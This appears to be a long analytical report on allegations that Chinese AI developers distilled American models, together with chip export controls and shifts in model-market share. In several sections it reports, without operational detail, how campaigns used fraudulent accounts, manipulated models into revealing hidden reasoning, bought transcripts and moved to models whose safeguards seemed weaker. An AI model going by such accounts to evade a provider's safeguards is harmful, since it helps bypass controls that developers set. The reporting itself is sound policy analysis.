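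Distillation can't supply a good base model, the chips to train one, the engineering needed to serve it cheaply to millions of people, or abilities that the teacher model lacks. Nobody can distil a model before getting access to it, so a developer that relied only on distillation would always trail by at least the time it takes to collect the teacher's answers and train on them.

### What the American companies allege

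OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, against DeepSeek, but declined to give Fortune (2025) details of its evidence. Disclosures became more specific in February 2026. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, as Just Security reported. Google said that a single campaign had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges by three Chinese developers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

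In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave far higher figures than both earlier counts.

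| Developer | Exchanges in the February disclosure | Exchanges in the September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
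| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, and Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of them. But the figures cover different periods. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, while Alibaba averaged 1.6 million if its campaign ran for the full three months. DeepSeek's rise from 150,000 exchanges to 12.1 million could mean that it distilled far more than before, that Anthropic became better at detecting it, or both.

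The 190 million exchanges also do not amount to 190 million training examples, because one agent task can take dozens of exchanges and some exchanges served other purposes. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems and research new model designs. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the answers for training. If true, those customers were relying on an American model without knowing it. Anthropic thinks one of them, who was trying to use Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse surveillance footage, was probably connected to the Chinese military.

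Moonshot has repeatedly denied the distillation charges. It credits Kimi K3's improvement to changes in the model's architecture, according to VOA. That explanation and Anthropic's charge could both be true, because a better architecture can make pretraining more productive and the developer can still train on Claude's answers afterwards. Kimi K3's weights are public, so other researchers can inspect its architecture, but the weights do not include a list of the texts it was trained on.

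When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on the R1 model in 2025, the company's researchers responded to the older charge about OpenAI by saying that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model had been trained on web pages containing AI-generated text. This reply predates the September allegations about Claude.

OpenAI made its most detailed accusation on 30 September 2026, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It said that users had manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning, the hidden record of how a model works through a task. OpenAI saw low-level activity from 1 July, then 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and had stopped the activity by 28 July. It attributed a "core cluster" to people working on Moonshot's behalf, but wasn't sure that all the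 activity was related. Tom's Hardware adds, in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, that the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and that OpenAI gave no success rate.

### What the US government alleges

In an April memo, the White House accused China of a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign to distil American models, ASIS International reported. In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials threatened sanctions over the model. Moonshot denied using distillation to produce it. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought it "too early" to judge if Moonshot had trained on his company's outputs.

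In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI set out the US government's fullest case in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports their claim that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to improve its models' reasoning.

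The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the scale shows how much the developers wanted the data, and is only weak evidence of how much the data improved their models.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it omits the cost of the distilled data. They are right that the figure is a poor guide to the total cost. DeepSeek's technical report had said the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

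China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) called the charges groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The claim that distillation is common is correct and undisputed. Anthropic says that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who wrote the April memo, called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models, as LawAI notes. MOFCOM's general defence of the technique doesn't address the American objection, which is to developers using false identities to get answers and training competing models on them, in breach of the terms of service.

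### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't verify the main charges because the evidence is in server logs that the American companies keep private. In February, Anthropic said that it had traced accounts through internet addresses, details attached to requests and information from industry partners. It said it had also matched some of Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff, and had seen MiniMax switch nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. These are sensible grounds for attribution, but readers have to trust Anthropic's description of them. OpenAI published no technical basis for blaming people linked to Moonshot, and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information "for security reasons" (*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, 2026).

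Independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google systems in tests in early July, according to Tom's Hardware. They could no longer do so after the companies responded to their report. The tests support the claim that a weakness existed, but they don't show who else used it.

Some of the accusations also fit poorly with public release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original versions of both DeepSeek models. The agencies may have meant later versions, or they may have carelessly combined several investigations into one list. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI releases for free.

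The claim that Kimi K3 was trained on Fable 5's outputs could be true, but only of a late round of post-training. Because of the June order, Moonshot would have had less than three weeks of access to Fable 5 before it released Kimi K3 on 16 July, too little time for Fable 5 to have shaped the whole model. Anthropic's September report ties Moonshot mainly to Opus models. It says that only one distillation case involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and the attempt to distill Fable that it describes was by Z.ai.

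Most of the activity OpenAI described came after Kimi K3's release, so it can hardly explain that model, though it could have helped a successor. The 151 million exchanges Anthropic counted from May can't have trained Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, which was already out in April. Anthropic says Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, so the earlier models must have drawn on exchanges outside that count.

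These problems weaken particular claims more than the general accusation. Two companies have separately accused Moonshot, and the agencies agree with them, although the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' data. Anthropic and OpenAI also have something to gain from their accusations, because they compete with these developers and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips.

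A person familiar with the Chinese companies told Reuters in November that Moonshot was now distilling more from Google's and Meta's models because Claude and ChatGPT had become harder to access, according to cash.ch. If the source is right, Moonshot's denials are hard to believe, but the claim comes from one unnamed person.

### How much does it help?

Published experiments show that distillation can work very well or hardly at all, depending on the data and the model being trained. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought the small models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and skill, the models improved little on tasks that their training examples didn't cover. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident style much faster than its abilities.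 Starting from a better base model helped more than adding imitation data.

Training a model on a stronger model's reasoning traces can work better than reinforcement learning alone. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek took an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters and trained it on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. The resulting model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1 itself. When DeepSeek instead gave the same base model large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher, it solved only 47 per cent. Distillation cost less and produced a better model, although DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the best existing models would require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had full access to the teacher model, which a company collecting answers from Claude would not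 have.

A small number of examples can be enough. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained another 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini, which raised its score on the same competition from about 27 per cent to 50 per cent. The examples probably taught the model to make better use of what it had learned in pretraining, since a thousand are too few to teach it much new mathematics.

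This makes OpenAI's 16,000 requests, if many succeeded, more worrying than a comparison with Anthropic's 190 million suggests. It also makes exchange counts a poor measure of benefit. If, for illustration, each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 useful tokens, the total would be 151 billion tokens, about 1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. That would be a minor addition to pretraining data, but 151 million exchanges is nearly 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used in its R1 experiment.

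Anthropic says that distillation gave "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agent work in its own research, using fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected. It published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the uplift was. In February it had said that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, which is a more cautious claim than the agencies' "critical core" and easier to defend.

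There are good reasons to doubt the stronger version. The experiments that worked best began with a capable Chinese base model, which a developer first had to pretrain. DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, that reinforcement learning could produce long reasoning without worked examples from a teacher model if the base model was large enough. Chinese developers can also learn from one another's open-weight models. Those models are weaker teachers than Claude, but anyone who runs them can see their full reasoning and the probability they assign to every possible next token.

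For a real model such as GLM-5.3, it is hard to tell how much of an improvement came from American outputs. According to Anthropic, Z.ai was collecting solutions to hacking exercises just before the model's jump on ExploitBench. The timing and subject are consistent with those solutions having contributed to the jump. But Z.ai's researchers wrote the exercises from public collections of vulnerabilities, and exercises that can be checked automatically can also be used for reinforcement learning, which could also have contributed. Separating the two effects would require training the same base model again without the American solutions, and only Z.ai could run that experiment.

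### What happens when American companies block it

American developers have made distillation harder since the spring. Anthropic looks for networks of linked accounts, blocks requests that resemble extraction, and can demand proof of identity from users it suspects. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before it answers, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. OpenAI fixed the weakness that users had exploited in July, and in November it tightened its terms for resellers.

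The agencies recommend going further and subtly altering answers to suspected distillers. A company might shorten the reasoning, vary its style or switch the account to a weaker model without notice. This would spoil some training data, but any legitimate customer the company misidentified would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing why.

Some evidence suggests that the safeguards work. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that one person familiar with Z.ai told Reuters the safeguards had partly delayed GLM-5.5, the company's next flagship. Reuters concluded that the American companies' efforts had slowed Chinese development more generally. Its sources also expect longer gaps between Moonshot's major releases, but they attribute this to the loss of computing power abroad.

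Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that blocking distillation would have an effect sooner, because it interferes with the post-training behind intermediate releases, while limits on rented computing power would do more damage to the pretraining of new flagships. This is consistent with the experiments, but less so with Z.ai's recent releases. On 23 November the company released GLM-5.4, an intermediate model built on an existing base, while its flagship was late. Chan could still be right if GLM-5.4 turns out to be a small improvement, or if Z.ai had collected the data for it before the safeguards tightened.

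Developers blocked from one source also turn to another. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to collect hacking solutions from Fable 5, gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and the other American company's model because it thought their protections were weaker. That account flatters Anthropic, but Moonshot's reported move to Google's and Meta's models follows the same pattern. Both companies' best models were still ahead of the best Chinese one in late November, so Moonshot could still learn from their outputs. Reuters' source didn't say which models Moonshot was using. Meta has published the weights of some of its models, and if Moonshot is using those, Meta can't cut it off by cancelling an account or hide the models' output probabilities from it.

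Developers can also get Claude's answers indirectly. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. New safeguards also can't take back the transcripts developers already have. The exchanges from this summer will remain usable, but they came mostly from Opus models that Anthropic has since surpassed. If American companies, including Google and Meta, prevent developers from obtaining their newer models' reasoning, the old transcripts will become less useful with each new generation.

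## Can Chinese developers train their next models without American chips?

A developer that loses access to Claude can keep using the transcripts it already has, or switch to Gemini. Lost computing power (compute) is harder to replace, because chip time can't be copied or saved for later, and pretraining a new base model takes millions of chip-hours.

Chinese developers can probably train models of about today's size on chips made in China, if they accept slower runs and more breakdowns. Whether they can train the larger flagships planned for 2027 is much less certain. Most won't have to manage entirely without American chips next year, because many are already in China. The US rule of November 2026 mainly threatens their access to the chips they rent abroad.

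### How much compute a training run takes

Developers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common estimate, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues popularised in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. Reading a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

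Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip has a top speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If each chip averages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or about 96 days on 30,000 chips.

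DeepSeek's technical report on V3 provides a check on that assumed speed. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Pretraining took about 2.7 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Each chip therefore averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, slightly below the assumed speed.

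Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, rates its Ascend 910C at a top speed of about 8 × 10^14 operations a second, four-fifths that of Nvidia's H100. The speed it reaches in training is less certain. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a paper by Huawei researchers, reports that training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips used 30 per cent of the chips' top speed. The table applies that share to the 910C and also shows the result at the 40 per cent assumed for Nvidia's chips. The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier US export rules.

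| Chip | Top speed (operations a second) | Useful share | Chip-days for 10^26 FLOP | Days on 30,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 40% | 2.9 million | 96 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 8 × 10^14 | 40% | 3.6 million | 121 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 8 × 10^14 | 30% | 4.8 million | 161 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.5 × 10^14 | 40% | 20 million | 650 |

On these numbers, a Chinese developer could make up for the 910C's lower speed by using 25 to 67 per cent more chips, or by waiting one to two months longer.

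A Chinese flagship model may also need much less than 10^26 FLOP. Z.ai designed GLM-5.5 with roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times. If 5 per cent of them were active and Z.ai used 30 trillion tokens (both figures are guesses), the final training run would take 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 78 days on 10,000 H100s or 130 days on 10,000 Ascend 910Cs. This estimate leaves out failed runs, experiments and post-training, which also need chips.

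### Nvidia chips already in China

Chinese companies bought Nvidia chips legally before each tightening of the American rules, and smugglers brought in more. The H20s among them are useful for running models but, as the table shows, poorly suited to large training runs.

The H200 would help much more, since it has the H100's top speed and more memory. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The US government was to receive a quarter of the proceeds. On 15 January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for licences covering such sales with case-by-case review.

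The Chinese government also has to allow the imports. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in February that Washington had approved small quantities for Chinese customers. Nvidia had not yet earned anything from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. Moonshot's search for chips abroad this autumn suggests that H200s have not become plentiful in China. This is only indirect evidence, because Moonshot has also been looking for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are too powerful to qualify under the January rule.

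### Chips made in China

Forecasts of Huawei's chip output made in 2025 vary. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, 50% more than Kessler's maximum. The research company SemiAnalysis argued that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with each processor, would limit production more than a shortage of processors.

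If Huawei met its 2026 target, those 600,000 chips could in principle complete about 45 training runs a year of 10^26 FLOP each, even at the lower useful share. One run would take only a small part of the supply. But Huawei's customers also need chips to answer users' requests, and a developer has to get thousands of chips into one place and keep them working together.

Keeping the chips in a training run working is difficult because they all depend on one another. When one fails, the others may have to stop and restart from the last saved copy of the model. The *Financial Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips, hit persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training. DeepSeek continued to use Ascend chips to run models.

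Chinese developers have made progress since then. In January 2026 Z.ai said that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend chips, though that model is far smaller than its flagship language models. Global Times has since reported Alibaba's claim that it trained its next generation of Qwen on chips of its own design. If that includes pretraining, it is the best sign so far that a Chinese developer can build a flagship model without Nvidia. But Alibaba sells both the chips and the model, so it has a commercial interest in making the claim.

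Huawei's next chips will not close the gap by themselves. In September 2025, Huawei said its planned Ascend 950 series would perform 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, about half the H100's speed. It intends to compensate by linking thousands of chips into a single system. That can provide enough computing power for a large training run, but it adds parts that can fail.

American policy also makes it harder to use Huawei's Ascend chips outside China. In May 2025, BIS warned that using them "risks violating" US export rules, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. A Malaysian data centre that hopes to keep buying from Nvidia therefore has good reason not to make up a shortage of Nvidia chips with Ascend ones.

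### Chips rented abroad

For several years, Chinese developers could use Nvidia's best chips without importing them. In October 2023 BIS prohibited unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The rule did not specify whether this covered data centres that owned the chips and rented them to Chinese customers. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the trade then grew, with Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

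In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 interview, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of the new capacity to ByteDance and other Chinese companies, some of it through American cloud providers.

Moonshot seems to depend on rented chips more than most Chinese developers do. According to cash.ch, an unnamed insider told Reuters that the company relied mainly on servers in South-East Asia. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Alibaba also relies heavily on overseas data centres, while other developers train on a mix of Nvidia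 and Chinese hardware.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this trade with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so the Hangzhou company's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese under this rule too.

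The rule requires whoever supplies or holds the chips, rather than the Chinese customer, to get a licence. If a data centre starts selling large amounts of compute to Chinese companies after receiving its chips, the owner, operator or other party making the transfer needs a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For the H100 this is

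989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. KIberblick rounds this to 750, or about 330 of the newer B200s.

At the speed assumed above, that many H100s could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about four months, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take them more than ten years. The allowance is enough for a lot of research and for serving customers, but far too small to pretrain a new flagship model.

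Chinese developers can't easily avoid the threshold by splitting a training run across several sites. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS counts data centres together if they operate as a single pooled resource, even if they are linked only digitally. Chips training the same model must constantly exchange results, which is the kind of connection the rule describes. A company could still rent several smaller, unconnected clusters to run finished models.

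Using an intermediary is risky too. BIS interprets the rule to cover a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Chip suppliers must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't say, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the Chinese customers.

Recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which products to show an online shopper, are exempt. This could help companies like Alibaba and ByteDance keep some of their foreign servers, but only if they use the exempt compute for nothing else.

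A second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. BIS chose these countries because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. A third part makes it harder for designers in certain countries to have advanced chips manufactured abroad, which could cut off another source of chips for Chinese developers.

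Data centres that were already selling large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS confirmed in guidance on 1 December that the deadline for some of these operators is 17 February 2027, according to VOA. Under the rule, those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a business that will need to replace its chips every few years.

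The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now also claims that some of this trade was always illegal, because its 2023 rule applied whenever a Chinese company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable. As recently as 31 May 2026, BIS had told genuine data-centre operators that they need not stop using their chips if they were otherwise following the regulations. BIS can argue that this condition excluded the operators it now has in mind, so a company that relied on the older, looser reading has reason to drop its Chinese customers well before February.

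Some of the industry has already reacted. Nvidia told its partners to stop delivering servers to four South-East Asian countries, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. Asian data centres have been approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting Nvidia's B300, another Blackwell chip, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in November, according to an index cited by The Business Times. The 7 per cent fall could have other causes, but one would expect prices to fall if Chinese customers were leaving the market.

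### Why Washington acted

The official explanation is that Chinese companies were getting around the restrictions on physical shipments. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said that cloud computing had made it easier to use American chips from countries that cannot buy them. The rule itself adds that models trained on such chips could help foreign governments with weapons, espionage and cyberattacks. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

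None of this was new in November, and BIS cited no particular incident in its press release. BIS had warned in May 2025 that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of prohibited military use. In January, the House voted overwhelmingly for the Remote Access Security Act (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). According to Morrison Foerster, the rule appeared when chip diversion was drawing worldwide attention and Congress was expected to examine the administration's record closely.

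The administration also seems to have been divided. According to the press release, the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely announce their own rules this way, and WilmerHale reads the phrase as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The disagreement could affect how generously BIS grants licences, which matters a great deal for Moonshot.

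### How long the delays might be

The available estimates come from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and later hoped to finish by the end of the year. The model was already late before the new rule took effect, partly because of American safeguards against distillation. One person said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times. By that person's account, the rule itself might add only a few months.

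Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all of its overseas compute. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so Kimi K4 would normally be due in January 2027. A twelve-month interval would delay it to around mid-2027. Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, reported in July that K4 would be significantly larger than K3, so training it would probably have strained Moonshot's compute supply more even without the rule.

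Moonshot's estimate of a twelve-month delay assumes the loss of all overseas access, but the rule still allows rentals below the threshold and licensed ones above it. Twelve months is therefore closer to a bad case than a central forecast. A developer may also find it convenient to blame Washington for a delay that has several causes. But Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to a report by The Information cited in *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026). The same article reports a source's view that the compute available to Moonshot inside China could not make up for losing its foreign supply.

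If K4 takes a year, Moonshot's lag behind the best American models could grow by up to six months, assuming American developers keep their present pace and Moonshot releases nothing comparable in the meantime. China's overall lag would grow less, because another developer could overtake Moonshot. DeepSeek and Z.ai are the obvious candidates, as both have worked with Huawei on training.

### Europe and smaller models

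Before the rule appeared, Moonshot was looking for Nvidia chips in Europe through neoclouds, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described the plan on 6 November as a way to use a gap in American law. The rule largely closed that gap two weeks later, because its threshold applies in Europe as well as in Malaysia.

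European data centres can still get new chips more easily than those in Malaysia, which now need a licence merely because of where they are, and can rent some of them to Moonshot below the threshold. This would suit Moonshot. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, it mainly wanted capacity for running models, though it also asked about clusters for training. Serving foreign customers from Europe would free chips elsewhere for training, unless Beijing's planned controls on Chinese models interfere.

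Another response is to get more out of smaller models. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, which reuses an existing 750-billion-parameter model, match models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If this is true, Z.ai has gained much of the benefit of a new flagship without a full pretraining run. But the company is still training the 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5, which suggests that it does not regard the new design as a complete substitute for size.

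More efficient models take less compute to train, whatever chips a developer uses. Under the formula above, halving the number of active parameters halves the compute for a given number of training tokens. But American developers can use similar methods on more and better chips, and they can easily study the designs of Chinese models whose weights are published. Smaller models can therefore help Chinese developers stay close to today's American level more easily than they can help them close the gap.

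### A wider gap now, less dependence later

Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the performance gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen in the near term. He told VOA that developers that have already adapted to Chinese hardware will have a head start, and that the change could eventually make the Chinese industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. He sees "the real benchmark" as how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform.

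Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for China's ability to train larger models. He thinks this ability depends on how much compute developers can get from the Nvidia chips they already have, and on whether Huawei's systems can run reliably for long periods. The earlier calculation supports his emphasis on reliability, because even at the lower useful share, 30,000 Ascend 910Cs would need only about two months longer than the same number of H100s, as long as they kept working.

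The first half of Chan's forecast is better supported than the second. Moving a training system from Nvidia to Huawei chips takes engineers' time even if it goes well, because they have to rewrite software and find new faults. Independence also requires Chinese factories to produce enough processors and memory year after year, while Nvidia's chips keep improving. Companies such as Moonshot had been able to put off the switch by renting chips abroad. The November rule makes the switch more urgent for them and gives Huawei customers that would have preferred Nvidia.

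American policy could still weaken that incentive. If Washington licenses large numbers of H200s for export and Beijing allows them in, Chinese developers could train their 2027 models in China on Nvidia chips. That would narrow the gap sooner but leave them exposed to the next change in American rules.

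## Who gains when an American model is withdrawn from foreign users?

US chip rules may slow Chinese developers down, but US restrictions on American models could help them sell their existing ones. Twelve days after the June order, the columnist Lo (2026) argued in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* that most foreigners who can't use the best American models will switch to "good enough" Chinese ones at a fraction of the price.

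The June traffic figures offer little support for this. Chinese models already led on a large public marketplace before the order, and their combined share hardly changed while the order was in force. Z.ai gained users, but more of them seem to have come from other Chinese developers than from Anthropic. The order changed how foreign companies and governments talk about American AI more than it changed what they bought.

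### Why a ban might work as an advertisement

A company that builds on a closed model can lose it overnight, as Fable 5's customers did, but it keeps any weights it has downloaded. A buyer should therefore accept a somewhat worse open-weight model if

p × D > B

where p is the chance of losing the closed model in a given month, D is the cost of the disruption, and B is the closed model's extra benefit per month. Suppose that D is $150,000 and B is $20,000. The open model is then the better choice once p exceeds about 13 per cent, and a ban makes buyers raise their estimate of p.

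But D depends on how well the buyer has prepared. If it keeps an open model tested and ready, a withdrawal might cost only $30,000, and switching in advance would make sense only if p exceeded 67 per cent. Many buyers may therefore do best to stay with Claude and keep a Chinese model in reserve. The analyst Poe Zhao similarly predicted "partial routing, not overnight replacement", as quoted in *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of the suspension on a personal website.

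The June order also had a limited effect. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies had built anything on it, and most customers could go back to the Claude model they had used the week before.

Z.ai still took advantage of the cut-off. It launched GLM-5.2 a day later, and its founder, Tang Jie, called the restrictions "deeply regrettable" while pointing out that his own model was open, according to Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reported that the company's shares rose by over 30 per cent on the following Monday. However, investors could have been reacting to the new model as well as the cut-off, so the rise doesn't show how much either contributed.

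### Traffic before, during and after the suspension

The best public figures come from OpenRouter, an American marketplace that gives programmers access to hundreds of models through a single API and publishes how many tokens each model handles. *Quantitative Analysis* used them to calculate each model developer's share of tokens for four weeks in June. The table groups its results.

| Share of tokens (%) | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
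|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi | 66.8 | 67.6 | 62.5 | 59.1 |
| All five Chinese developers | 66.8 | 67.6 | 67.2 | 65.8 |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Z.ai took the share that Anthropic lost. But Anthropic lost 3.1 points after the week of the order, while the other four Chinese developers lost 8.5. The comparison also makes Anthropic's loss look larger because it starts from the week Fable 5 launched. In the last week of June, with Fable 5 switched off, Anthropic handled about 5.6 trillion tokens, roughly a fifth more than in the week before the launch.

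The daily figures are more informative than the weekly ones. An older Z.ai model, GLM-5.1, which the weekly table seems to leave out, had been handling about 63 billion tokens a day. Its traffic fell to around 40 billion over the weekend after the order and was still only 50 billion on Monday 15 June. Z.ai's traffic rose sharply on Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 appeared on OpenRouter, and reached 600 billion on Wednesday. If the loss of Fable 5 had been driving customers to Z.ai, some should have arrived before GLM-5.2 did.

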